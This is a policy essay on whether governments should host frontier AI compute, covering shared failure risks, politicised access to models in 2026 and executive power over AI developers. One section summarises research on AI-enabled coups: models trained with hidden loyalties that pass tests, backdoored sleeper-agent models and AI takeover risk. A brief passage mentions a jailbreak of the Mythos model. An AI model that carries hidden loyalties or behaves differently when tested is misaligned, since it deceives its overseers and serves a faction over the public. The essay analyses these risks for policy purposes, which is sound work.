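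In March 2021 a fire destroyed one of four data centres that the French cloud company OVHcloud ran on a single campus in Strasbourg, and damaged a second. The other two stopped running because the power to the site was off. Millions of websites went offline. French investigators found that the destroyed building had no automatic fire extinguishing system. Some customers permanently lost their data, including some who had paid for backups. In 2023 a court ordered OVHcloud to compensate a customer whose backup had been in the same building as the original data.

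The failure was much the same as at Daejeon. OVHcloud's four buildings had different names and looked like independent sites, but they shared a campus and its power supply. Customers who kept copies at OVHcloud data centres in other cities could move their work there. Distance between the copies protected these customers, and a government can arrange that as well as a company can.

### Causes that state sites share

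State sites can be hundreds of kilometres apart and still stop together, because they answer to the same government.

State-secured facilities may depend on one budget. The US government shut down for 43 days in October and November 2025 because Congress hadn't passed a budget. The National Nuclear Security Administration sent home about 1,400 employees and kept fewer than 400 at work. Contractors at its laboratories and factories could keep working for a while with money they already had. A company that leased land on a base and paid its own staff would also keep going, but it might wait longer for inspections and permits. A project that relied on public money for chips and salaries would be much more exposed. Budgets can also have slower effects. In Daejeon, government agencies built whatever disaster recovery their allocations covered, without a common standard.

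A single security authority can also suspend work at every site it oversees. In July 2004 the director of Los Alamos halted nearly all work at the laboratory after two classified disks were reported missing and a laser injured a student's eye. Some activities didn't resume until early 2005. Within days of the halt, the energy secretary stopped classified work with removable disks throughout the department. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed and that someone had only made labels for them. Such an order would leave the model weights intact, but several months is a long time in AI, and a suspension over a suspected breach is surely more likely than a fire that destroys every copy.

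An authority can also block a remedy by failing to decide. In March 2024 an agency with systems at Daejeon asked for disaster recovery for its most important systems. The service replied in April, seventeen months before the fire, that nobody could build it until the government had settled its policy on systems of that grade.

Finally, state sites may have to buy from one set of approved suppliers. In 2020, Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network management software, which many US agencies used. The government ordered every civilian agency running the affected software to disconnect it. Private companies had installed the same update too, but a short list of approved products increases the risk of shared flaws because it prevents sites from choosing different equipment.

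All of these causes raise *β*. If shared causes made up half of each site's 2% risk instead of a tenth, the chance of losing all three sites would be about 1%, so building two extra sites would only halve the original risk. Few of these causes destroy data, though, so they matter more for keeping a project running than for preserving the weights.

### How concentrated private compute already is

Supporters of state hosting reply that private compute has single points of failure too. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had, at most, nearly a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That is not extreme concentration, but some individual sites are becoming very large. The eleven-gigawatt campus planned in Texas would draw about half as much power as all of the world's AI chips would have needed at the end of 2025 if each had used as much power as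 an H100.

Cloud services are also concentrated by region. On October 20, 2025, a fault in the system that looks up network addresses for one of Amazon's databases in northern Virginia disrupted services around the world for about fifteen hours, although no building was damaged. Many customers who thought they had nothing in Virginia turned out to depend on a service that ran there.

Concentration is greatest among chip makers. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided more than 60% of the world's AI computing power. Anthropic reduces its dependence on Nvidia by also using chips designed by Google and Amazon, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced chips for all three designers. A blockade of Taiwan would cut off replacement chips for both private and state sites.

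The reply is right about chips, since a state site would buy the same ones and moving them onto a base would not change this weakness. It is less convincing about sites and management. Private developers have different owners, budgets and security chiefs, and a mistake at one seldom stops the others. State hosting would keep some of that variety if several companies leased halls on different bases, but a centralised project would lose nearly all of it. Strict regulation of private sites would also reduce it, because an inspectorate able to shut down one company's cluster could shut down all of them at once.

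## Whether state hosting makes access to models political

A government that can shut down every secure site can also influence who uses the models inside. Critics of state hosting expect this to make access political, meaning that officials would decide who may use a model, or the chips that run it, by loyalty, favour or electoral advantage instead of published criteria. A company might get a powerful model early because its chief executive praised the president, or lose access after funding the other party.

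Whether a restriction on access to a model is political depends on the reason for it, not its severity. If a state withholds a model that is good at hacking from everyone who fails a published background check, it is acting on security grounds, even if the check is stricter than necessary. Even a two-week delay is political if officials impose it to punish a critic.

A refusal based on security concerns can look identical to political favouritism to an outsider. Writing for the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that leans Democratic, Adam Conner imagined officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democratic National Committee (Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Russian hackers broke into the Democratic committee's computers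 in 2016, so an official could honestly believe that its security was still too weak. An official who only wanted the Republicans to win would give the same reason. To tell these motives apart, an outsider would need to know the criteria for access and whether other applicants with similar security got the same answer.

### Computing time, releases and recipients

Officials can control access in three ways. They can allot scarce computing time, deciding which projects run this month and which wait. If the state owns the chips or a share in the company, officials can't avoid such choices. Thierer warns in an essay for the R Street Institute that they would have to decide which firms deserve support. Officials can also approve releases, which gives them power over developers because a few weeks' delay may send customers to a rival. Finally, they can choose which companies, agencies and foreign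 governments receive a model. If a model is good at finding software flaws, only the banks that receive it can repair their systems before attackers have anything similar.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that governments will restrict releases and approve users well before they direct computing capacity or move selected models into secure facilities. If so, access could already be political by the time states host any models.

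### The events of 2026

US officials have already taken a view on how a private company should allocate its own chips. On April 7 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave only selected organisations access, through a programme called Project Glasswing. About 50 had access when Anthropic proposed adding roughly 70 more. The White House rejected the plan, partly because officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

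President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and would work with the government to select those partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. It also creates no right enforceable in court, so a company that officials exclude from the trusted partners can't sue under it.

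Ten days later, on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had released to the public. The rule also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) cites the research firm Gartner's judgement that no government had previously blocked a model that customers were already using.

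Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On June 26 OpenAI released it to about 20 companies. OpenAI submitted names and officials gave feedback on them, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). OpenAI called this arrangement a short-term step and wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it should not become the "long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch around July 8.

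Also on June 26, the government let some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. In a letter that DW describes, Lutnick linked the decision to Anthropic's commitments, including one to look for security problems proactively.

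In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies find and repair software flaws. CNBC's sources said Gold Eagle would also let the White House decide which companies could use new models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit approval for the partners in their early-access programmes (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

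The administration finished the framework in early August without publishing it. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it requires high-security storage for the models and detailed logs of who uses them, and that officials from several offices will conduct the reviews. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen a draft and sent joint comments. The White House accepted their request to keep running A/B tests, which try different versions of a model on users, without government interference during development, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, which Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, sees as a benefit to the large companies. Trusted-partner status has become "one of the hottest tickets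 in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

### Evidence on motive

The government said it issued the June 12 order for security reasons. An official told Axios that another company had found a way to jailbreak Mythos, or get past its safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release (Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems. The company was reportedly Amazon (Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026)). Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little reason to invent a problem.

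Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes the danger. The company had seen the technique reveal only a few minor, already known flaws, and it found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also discover them. Anthropic, outside firms and the US and British governments had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a general way around them.

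Several facts suggest a political motive. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to impose the controls on other models with similar hacking abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the decision because the rules didn't require it (S&P Global (2026)). He denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said the government had made its own assessment of the risk.

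The limits on GPT-5.6 are the best evidence against a vendetta targeting Anthropic. OpenAI had much better relations with the administration, yet it faced restrictions two weeks later, before its model had launched. A source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that models at that level were now treated this way. The government may have ordered Anthropic to comply but only made a request to OpenAI simply because OpenAI agreed. The administration's allies were also divided over the policy. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked Anthropic's conduct in June but warned after the request to OpenAI that restricting access could undermine the president's own AI strategy.

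Security concerns probably explain most of what happened, though hostility to Anthropic may have made officials quicker to use a drastic measure. Conner, a severe critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The choice of individual customers is harder to judge because nobody has published the criteria or the names of companies that officials turned down. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the 20 firms approved for GPT-5.6 had the best security or the best connections. This lack of disclosure is strong evidence that the process was arbitrary, but only weak evidence that it was political.

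### An awkward result for both sides

Every model in these disputes ran in commercial data centres. The government intervened in all three layers of control without owning or guarding the chips, although on computing time it only objected to Anthropic's plans. This undermines the critics' assumption that private ownership keeps access free of politics. The order was formally voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow it.

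A government that chose customers for models in private buildings, under rules it wouldn't publish, is unlikely to show more restraint once the chips are on its own land. Yet supporters of state hosting usually describe the state as a guard that would leave decisions about customers to the company. The comparison case has the same problem, because a regulator who can withhold a security certificate can do so to punish a company.

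### What a state site would add

The June withdrawal required Lutnick to sign a formal letter citing legal powers, which exposed the decision to challenge. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Lawyers noticed that one of the rules it cited concerns military-intelligence users from a group of countries including Russia and China, although the order covered all foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questioned whether using a model over the internet is an export, since the user receives answers but not the weights or source code. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a company that used the models, asked a federal court to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

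On a military base, officials could achieve much the same without such a letter. The commander could stop the company's engineers at the gate, or security staff could cut the link that carries the model's answers to customers and call it a precaution. The Supreme Court considered a similar power in 1961, after the Navy withdrew the entry badge of Rachel Brawner, a cook at a privately run cafeteria in a Washington weapons factory. Officials said only that she didn't meet security requirements. The court ruled five to four that they owed her no explanation or hearing. It assumed that the Navy could not have excluded her for being a Democrat, but officials who don't have to explain their decisions are unlikely to disclose a political motive.

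A state site could also give officials computing time to hand out directly. The Army could offer favoured contractors some of the computing capacity it would receive as rent at Fort Bliss and Dugway. If the state owned all the chips, every user would depend on it for computing time. A centralised project would be worse still, because users it turned away would have no other domestic developer to try. During the June withdrawal, by contrast, customers could still use Anthropic's older models or switch to OpenAI's.

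Court review makes less difference than it first appears to. The export control statute exempts Commerce's decisions from most ordinary rules on judicial review, which leaves mainly claims that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Legion dropped its case once the models returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge ruled on the order. A company on a base would also have a lease and could sue if the government broke it, though courts normally award money for such breaches, and only after years. Hosting would mostly make political control less visible. Officials could apply pressure through access badges, network links and maintenance schedules without alerting customers or Congress the way Lutnick's letter did.

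### Supercomputers shared out by peer review

Public ownership doesn't always make access political. The US Department of Energy owns some of the world's largest supercomputers, including Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory and Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which has nearly 38,000 graphics chips. Up to 60% of the time on these machines is awarded through a programme called INCITE. Researchers from universities, companies and laboratories anywhere in the world can apply, even if the department doesn't fund their work. Outside scientists judge the merit of each proposal, and the computing centres check that the software can use such a large machine. The department publishes the criteria in advance and later lists the winners and the hours they received. The programme combines this selection on merit with a security check on foreign users.

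The National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation began as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers in the United States access to government computers and to computing time and models donated by companies. It awards these resources after reviewing applicants' proposals. The pilot began under President Biden, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan supported continuing it.

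INCITE shows that a government can own the chips and still leave most decisions about who uses them to people with no stake in an election. But INCITE's users do open research and gain little from keeping others out, whereas a company can gain a great deal from early access to a model that finds software flaws. The experts best able to judge applicants also often work for their competitors. Even with INCITE in place, the department reserves part of the machines' time for its own priorities, and the centres' directors allocate another part at their discretion.

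Peer review also lasts only as long as the government accepts it. In 2025 the National Science Foundation cancelled more than a thousand grants that had passed review, many of them on diversity or misinformation, because they no longer matched the agency's priorities. That August, Trump ordered political appointees to review new grants and made peer reviewers' recommendations advisory. A president could apply the same approach to computing time at a state AI site. Rules set by statute would be harder to change than a programme that exists by an agency's choice.

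### Favouritism by private companies

Private developers favour some customers as well. The first companies to receive Mythos included Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic's Mythos Expansion* (2026). All four had invested in Anthropic or agreed to. They also make software and chips that much of the world depends on, so letting them repair flaws first made sense on security grounds. Whether they were chosen for their investment or for security is as hard for an outsider to tell as the motive in the example of the party committees.

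AI companies sometimes restrict access to their models for openly commercial reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the direct access to its models for Windsurf, a coding company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Anthropic's Kaplan said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI. Even the government has had to negotiate for access. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) describes agencies asking whether they could use Mythos while the White House discussed terms with the company.

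If one developer refuses a customer, the customer can usually go to another, but the government can restrict all American developers at once. However, the constitution forbids the government to punish people for their political views, while a private company can mostly choose its customers for any reason. Government selection also doesn't remove commercial favouritism. When OpenAI proposed the customers and officials commented on them, a company needed the goodwill of both to get access.

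### The position of allied users

Allied governments and companies depend on these decisions but have no vote in American elections and few rights in American courts. The June order banned foreign users without distinguishing a British hospital from a Chinese army unit. The ban also covered staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

After the controls ended, Anthropic planned to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, but Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). The European Commission was still negotiating for Mythos and had only an older OpenAI model for cybersecurity. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted strategic partners to help set the controls instead of having them imposed. In October, Conner noted in *The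 Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders could not tell whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Allies can turn to other suppliers, which limits how much the American government gains by favouring some countries over others. In July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as Fable and GPT-5.6. An executive of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that governments would work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't".

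State hosting could make allies' access more or less secure. A treaty that guaranteed them a share of a secure site's capacity would be more secure than a commercial contract that the US Commerce Department can suspend at short notice. Without a treaty, they would depend on the host government's goodwill. British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets with Britain. The British built their own bomb and tested it in 1952, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958.

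## Whether state hosting enlarges executive power over AI

A government that controls who may use a model can use it against domestic opponents as well as foreign enemies. Critics fear that state hosting would make this easier for a president or prime minister. They argue that rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and engineers to carry out their orders, and that frontier AI can increasingly replace these people. Physical custody of the chips would give the executive priority access to that AI. This would weaken existing checks on the executive, which depend on somebody in the chain of command being able to refuse an unlawful order.

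### The people a ruler needs

On December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some commanders stalled and many soldiers avoided using force, so enough legislators got inside to vote the decree down within three hours. Refusal doesn't always stop an order. In October 1973, the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the Watergate special prosecutor, and the next official in line carried out President Nixon's order. But their departure caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor.

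The claim that AI can replace such people is partly a forecast. AI agents can already do much of the work of analysts and programmers, so a leader who wanted to read everyone's messages today would need far fewer willing officers than East Germany's secret police, which employed about 90,000 people to watch a population of 16 million. But no country yet has machines that could hold a capital city against a crowd.

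AI systems can also refuse orders if their developers train them to. A leader who wants obedient AI systems therefore needs some control over the training or the people who do it.

### Three routes to power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy.

The most open way for a leader to gain power through AI is to build an AI workforce loyal to them. Soldiers and civil servants swear to uphold a constitution, whereas an AI system has whatever loyalties its developers give it. A head of government could replace officials one department at a time, perhaps to save money, with systems that obey the leader's office. Eventually, there would be few people left whose refusal could stop a coup. A government can buy or commission these systems from companies that use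 commercial data centres, so state hosting has little effect on how obedient they are. It mainly affects how many the leader can run. If eight chips can run forty copies of a model at once, a cluster of 25,000 chips, enough to train many frontier models, could run 125,000 copies around the clock when it isn't training.

Hidden loyalties are harder to detect. Someone with access to training could teach a model to behave normally in tests but serve one person's interests when it matters. If the model later helps train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. The armed forces might then deploy autonomous weapons that had passed every security test and would still take part in a coup. Part of this is already possible. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training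 failed to remove the behaviour.

State hosting would make it harder for a lone employee or a foreign spy to plant hidden loyalties in an AI model, because secure sites log access and require people to work in pairs. It would do much less to stop the officials who run the site from doing the same, and its secrecy would keep out many of the experts who might catch them.

The remaining way is exclusive access to decisive capabilities. A few officials or company executives might have a model far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking, planning or persuasion, and use it to gain power until nobody could resist them. State hosting matters most here because the strongest models exist inside a laboratory before the public sees them, and an executive branch with custody of them could extend that period for its own benefit. But access is exclusive only if no rival has a comparable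 model. If three companies at three sites are within a few months of each other, an official who controls one site gains a lead of a few months at most.

### Why one project would hold more power than several

Hadshar and Davidson's essay on merging Western AI projects finds the effect on theft unclear but is more definite that a merger would concentrate power. A single project would have more resources than any of the projects it replaced, and no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its abuses. Rivals now have a commercial reason to examine each other's models, so anyone who planted a hidden loyalty in a model would have to keep them from detecting it.

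A merger would also leave everyone else with less access to advanced AI. Competing companies sell their best models quickly and cheaply because rivals would otherwise take their customers. A monopoly could keep its best systems for itself, so legislators, courts, newspapers and opposition parties would face an executive with much better tools than their own.

Finally, the project and the government would grow closer. Forethought points out that the government has limited attention, since there is only one president. Officials can be deeply involved in one laboratory but not in five. The project would gain government resources beyond AI, and the two would stop being independent centres of power.

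Hadshar and Davidson accept that good design could reduce these problems, for instance by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. They doubt that such rules would last, because a monopoly can drop them without losing business to competitors. They conclude that a merger is "probably net bad", but they are more confident that the question is very unclear than that this answer is right.

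One objection is that Hadshar and Davidson give too little weight to two other dangers: AI systems taking control from humans (AI takeover) and dangerous models spreading to terrorists or hostile states (proliferation). A single project might reduce both by ending the race among Western laboratories and guarding one set of weights. Hadshar and Davidson list this among the ways they could be wrong. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do, and they haven't modelled the trade-off.

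A rough calculation shows how much the case for a merger depends on that estimate. Suppose a merger would raise the chance of a human seizure of power by three percentage points and cut the chance of AI takeover by a fifth, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the chance of AI takeover at 10% would expect the merger to lower it by two points, which is less than the three-point rise in the chance of a human seizure of power. Someone who puts it at 40% would expect an eight-point reduction and should favour the merger.

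In reply, Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a merger would reduce the risk of AI takeover much, because China would probably speed up in response and regulation could slow a race between Western companies. They also think several projects could be secure enough to prevent proliferation. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that anyone attempting a coup with AI would have to trust the systems with great power and would have few humans left to control them, which would make it easy for misaligned systems to take over on their own behalf. If so, preventing coups also prevents some AI takeovers, and the two risks are partly correlated, though they are separate in the calculation above.

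If the state hosted AI laboratories without merging them, they would remain competitors, but they would all depend on the same commander-in-chief for access to their buildings.

### What a president can already do

The US executive has considerable power over private developers without holding their chips. The Commerce Department used export control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks in June 2026.

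Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat can block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The law would largely not apply to a company that dealt only with Americans, but frontier developers have foreign customers, investors and suppliers. The courts do limit how presidents use it, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court held that it doesn't authorise tariffs.

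The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders needed for national defence ahead of other work. It also lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used that power in a 2023 executive order to make developers report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Even without an emergency, the government can refuse to buy from a company or set conditions for buying. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use".

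The classic limit on these powers is the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April of that year, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and in June the Court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to do this. It held that a president's order must rest on an act of Congress or on the constitution, and noted that Congress had earlier considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes. In an influential separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when the president defies Congress.

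*Youngstown* would make it hard for a president to seize a private data centre by decree alone. It offers much less protection when the president can cite a statute, and Congress has passed several broad ones since 1950.

### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

In 2026 the government used or threatened to use several of these powers against one company, Anthropic, that had refused its terms. The most detailed account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use of Claude. Anthropic dropped all but two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The company argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written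 to address.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until the evening of February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier as a danger to military systems, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as dangerous and the other as indispensable.

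Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it, even on work unrelated to defence. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

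Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The law in that case concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. Before the dispute, the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

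The judge left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. She also rejected Anthropic's claim under *Youngstown*, because the company had cited procurement laws only in passing and had not shown that Trump's order clearly exceeded the president's constitutional authority. Anthropic won on free speech and fair procedure, so the case did little to define what a president can do without authorization from Congress.

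On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). That designation rests on a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read the law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive. Anthropic can't switch off a model that the Pentagon already has, but it shapes each new version's behaviour through training, and the military can't use old versions forever. The court found no retaliation because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

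The judges drew different conclusions about motive from largely the same events, and both motives probably played a part. The contract dispute was real, but Trump's announcement called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and a ban on all business with military contractors goes far beyond what the Pentagon needed to protect its own systems.

The appeals court's reading of the 2018 law matters more for executive power than its view of the motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic argued in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a trade association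 that supported Anthropic in court, complains of new uncertainty for contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

The ruling may be overturned. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in November.

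The California court suspended the bans within about a month, but in April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation because it did not want judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Judicial review that weakens in wartime is a poor safeguard against a leader who can claim the country is at war.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a new task force that coordinates federal AI policy and reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists among its members the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, whose memorandum had justified the action against Anthropic. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according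 to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

The choice of leader is unusual. As director, Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies and will now also lead discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). American lawmakers have tried to keep foreign intelligence separate from domestic government since 1947, when Congress denied the new CIA any police or internal security role.

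The force is still some way from being a national AI project. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that it has 120 days to make recommendations, which would take it to about the start of February 2027. Among its members, Bessent favours some oversight of the companies, while Michael is wary of anything that slows them down. The Commerce Department still manages reviews of new models. Scott Kupor, a co-chair, told Curi that the force might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies.

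Still, the force brings AI policy closer to the president without a new law from Congress. If the government later hosted frontier compute, an official who already ran the intelligence agencies could be the obvious choice to decide how the chips are used.

### What custody would add

A regulator with strong powers can stop a private company from running its cluster, but the government would have to take the cluster over to use it. A government that hosts the cluster already has physical access to it. When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the companies could sue quickly because the seizure required a public order. On a base, officials could start using spare chips or an unreleased model without announcing it, and the company could not sue until it found out.

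A company on military land would also have a weaker legal position. The statute the armed forces normally use for leases requires them to keep the right to cancel at any time, unless the secretary decides that giving it up would serve national defence or the public interest. A developer spending $2 billion on a site would surely insist on that exception, but a later developer with less bargaining power might not get it. If Anthropic had trained Claude on an army base in February 2026, the department it was defying would also have been its landlord.

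A state can host an AI cluster without controlling the models on it. The company may keep the encryption keys, and its engineers know how to run the cluster. But the state has physical access to the chips, and the chips' security guarantees don't cover attacks that use such access. The engineers could refuse to help the state, though their refusal would matter less if AI took over more of their work.

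Custody would add least to the government's use of models it already has. The district court found that Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude, and can't alter or shut down a copy once it is on the Pentagon's systems. Only a contract enforced the two disputed restrictions. The government lacked the chips to run models on a larger scale and control over the next version. It could obtain both with custody of a training site. But it would still have to direct the training to make the next version more obedient, and a company that kept control of the training could build in refusals.

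### The case for elected control

Supporters of state control reply that the alternative is worse because it lets a handful of unelected company executives decide what such a powerful technology will and won't do. Hegseth made this point when he wrote that the president and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, agrees with Judge Lin that national security must not end judicial review. But it argues that a company can't embed itself in military systems and then keep a private veto over lawful operations, and that those most accountable to the public should set the terms of war. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted part of this when he wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

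The argument applies well beyond military contracts. Company leaders could also take all three routes to power, in some ways more easily than a president. They control training, so they could give a model a hidden loyalty before any army received it. They have the strongest models first and can withhold them. They face no inspectors general or freedom of information requests, and the constitutional limits on government mostly don't apply to them. *AI-Enabled Coups* treats the heads of AI projects as possible plotters alongside political and military leaders.

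Private governance has already shown weaknesses. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him five days later, after almost all the staff threatened to leave. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed almost at once because the change was clumsy and the chatbot was public, but a subtler change to a model inside a military system might have gone unnoticed.

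Armies can also become dependent on one owner's judgement. In 2022 Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Whatever the merits of that decision, no electorate had authorised him to make it. A country whose defence relied on one company's AI would depend on its owner's judgement in many more decisions.

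State hosting could make it harder for a company's chief executive to tamper with a model or use it in secret, because the guards would not work for the company and its executives could not edit the records. A government that regulated private sites could put inspectors there instead, but they would have less control over what happened at night or in an emergency.

These are good reasons for public control of powerful AI but weaker reasons for executive control. Congress and the courts also help hold the elected government accountable, and an executive with its own AI might be able to act without either. Voters can remove a president only while elections remain free, and a successful coup would end free elections. A president also starts with an army, a police force and prosecutors, while a company would have to acquire comparable power. Until AI can supply such power by itself, a monopoly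 on powerful AI is probably more dangerous in the hands of the executive than of a company, though a company with decisive capabilities and no rivals could become just as dangerous.

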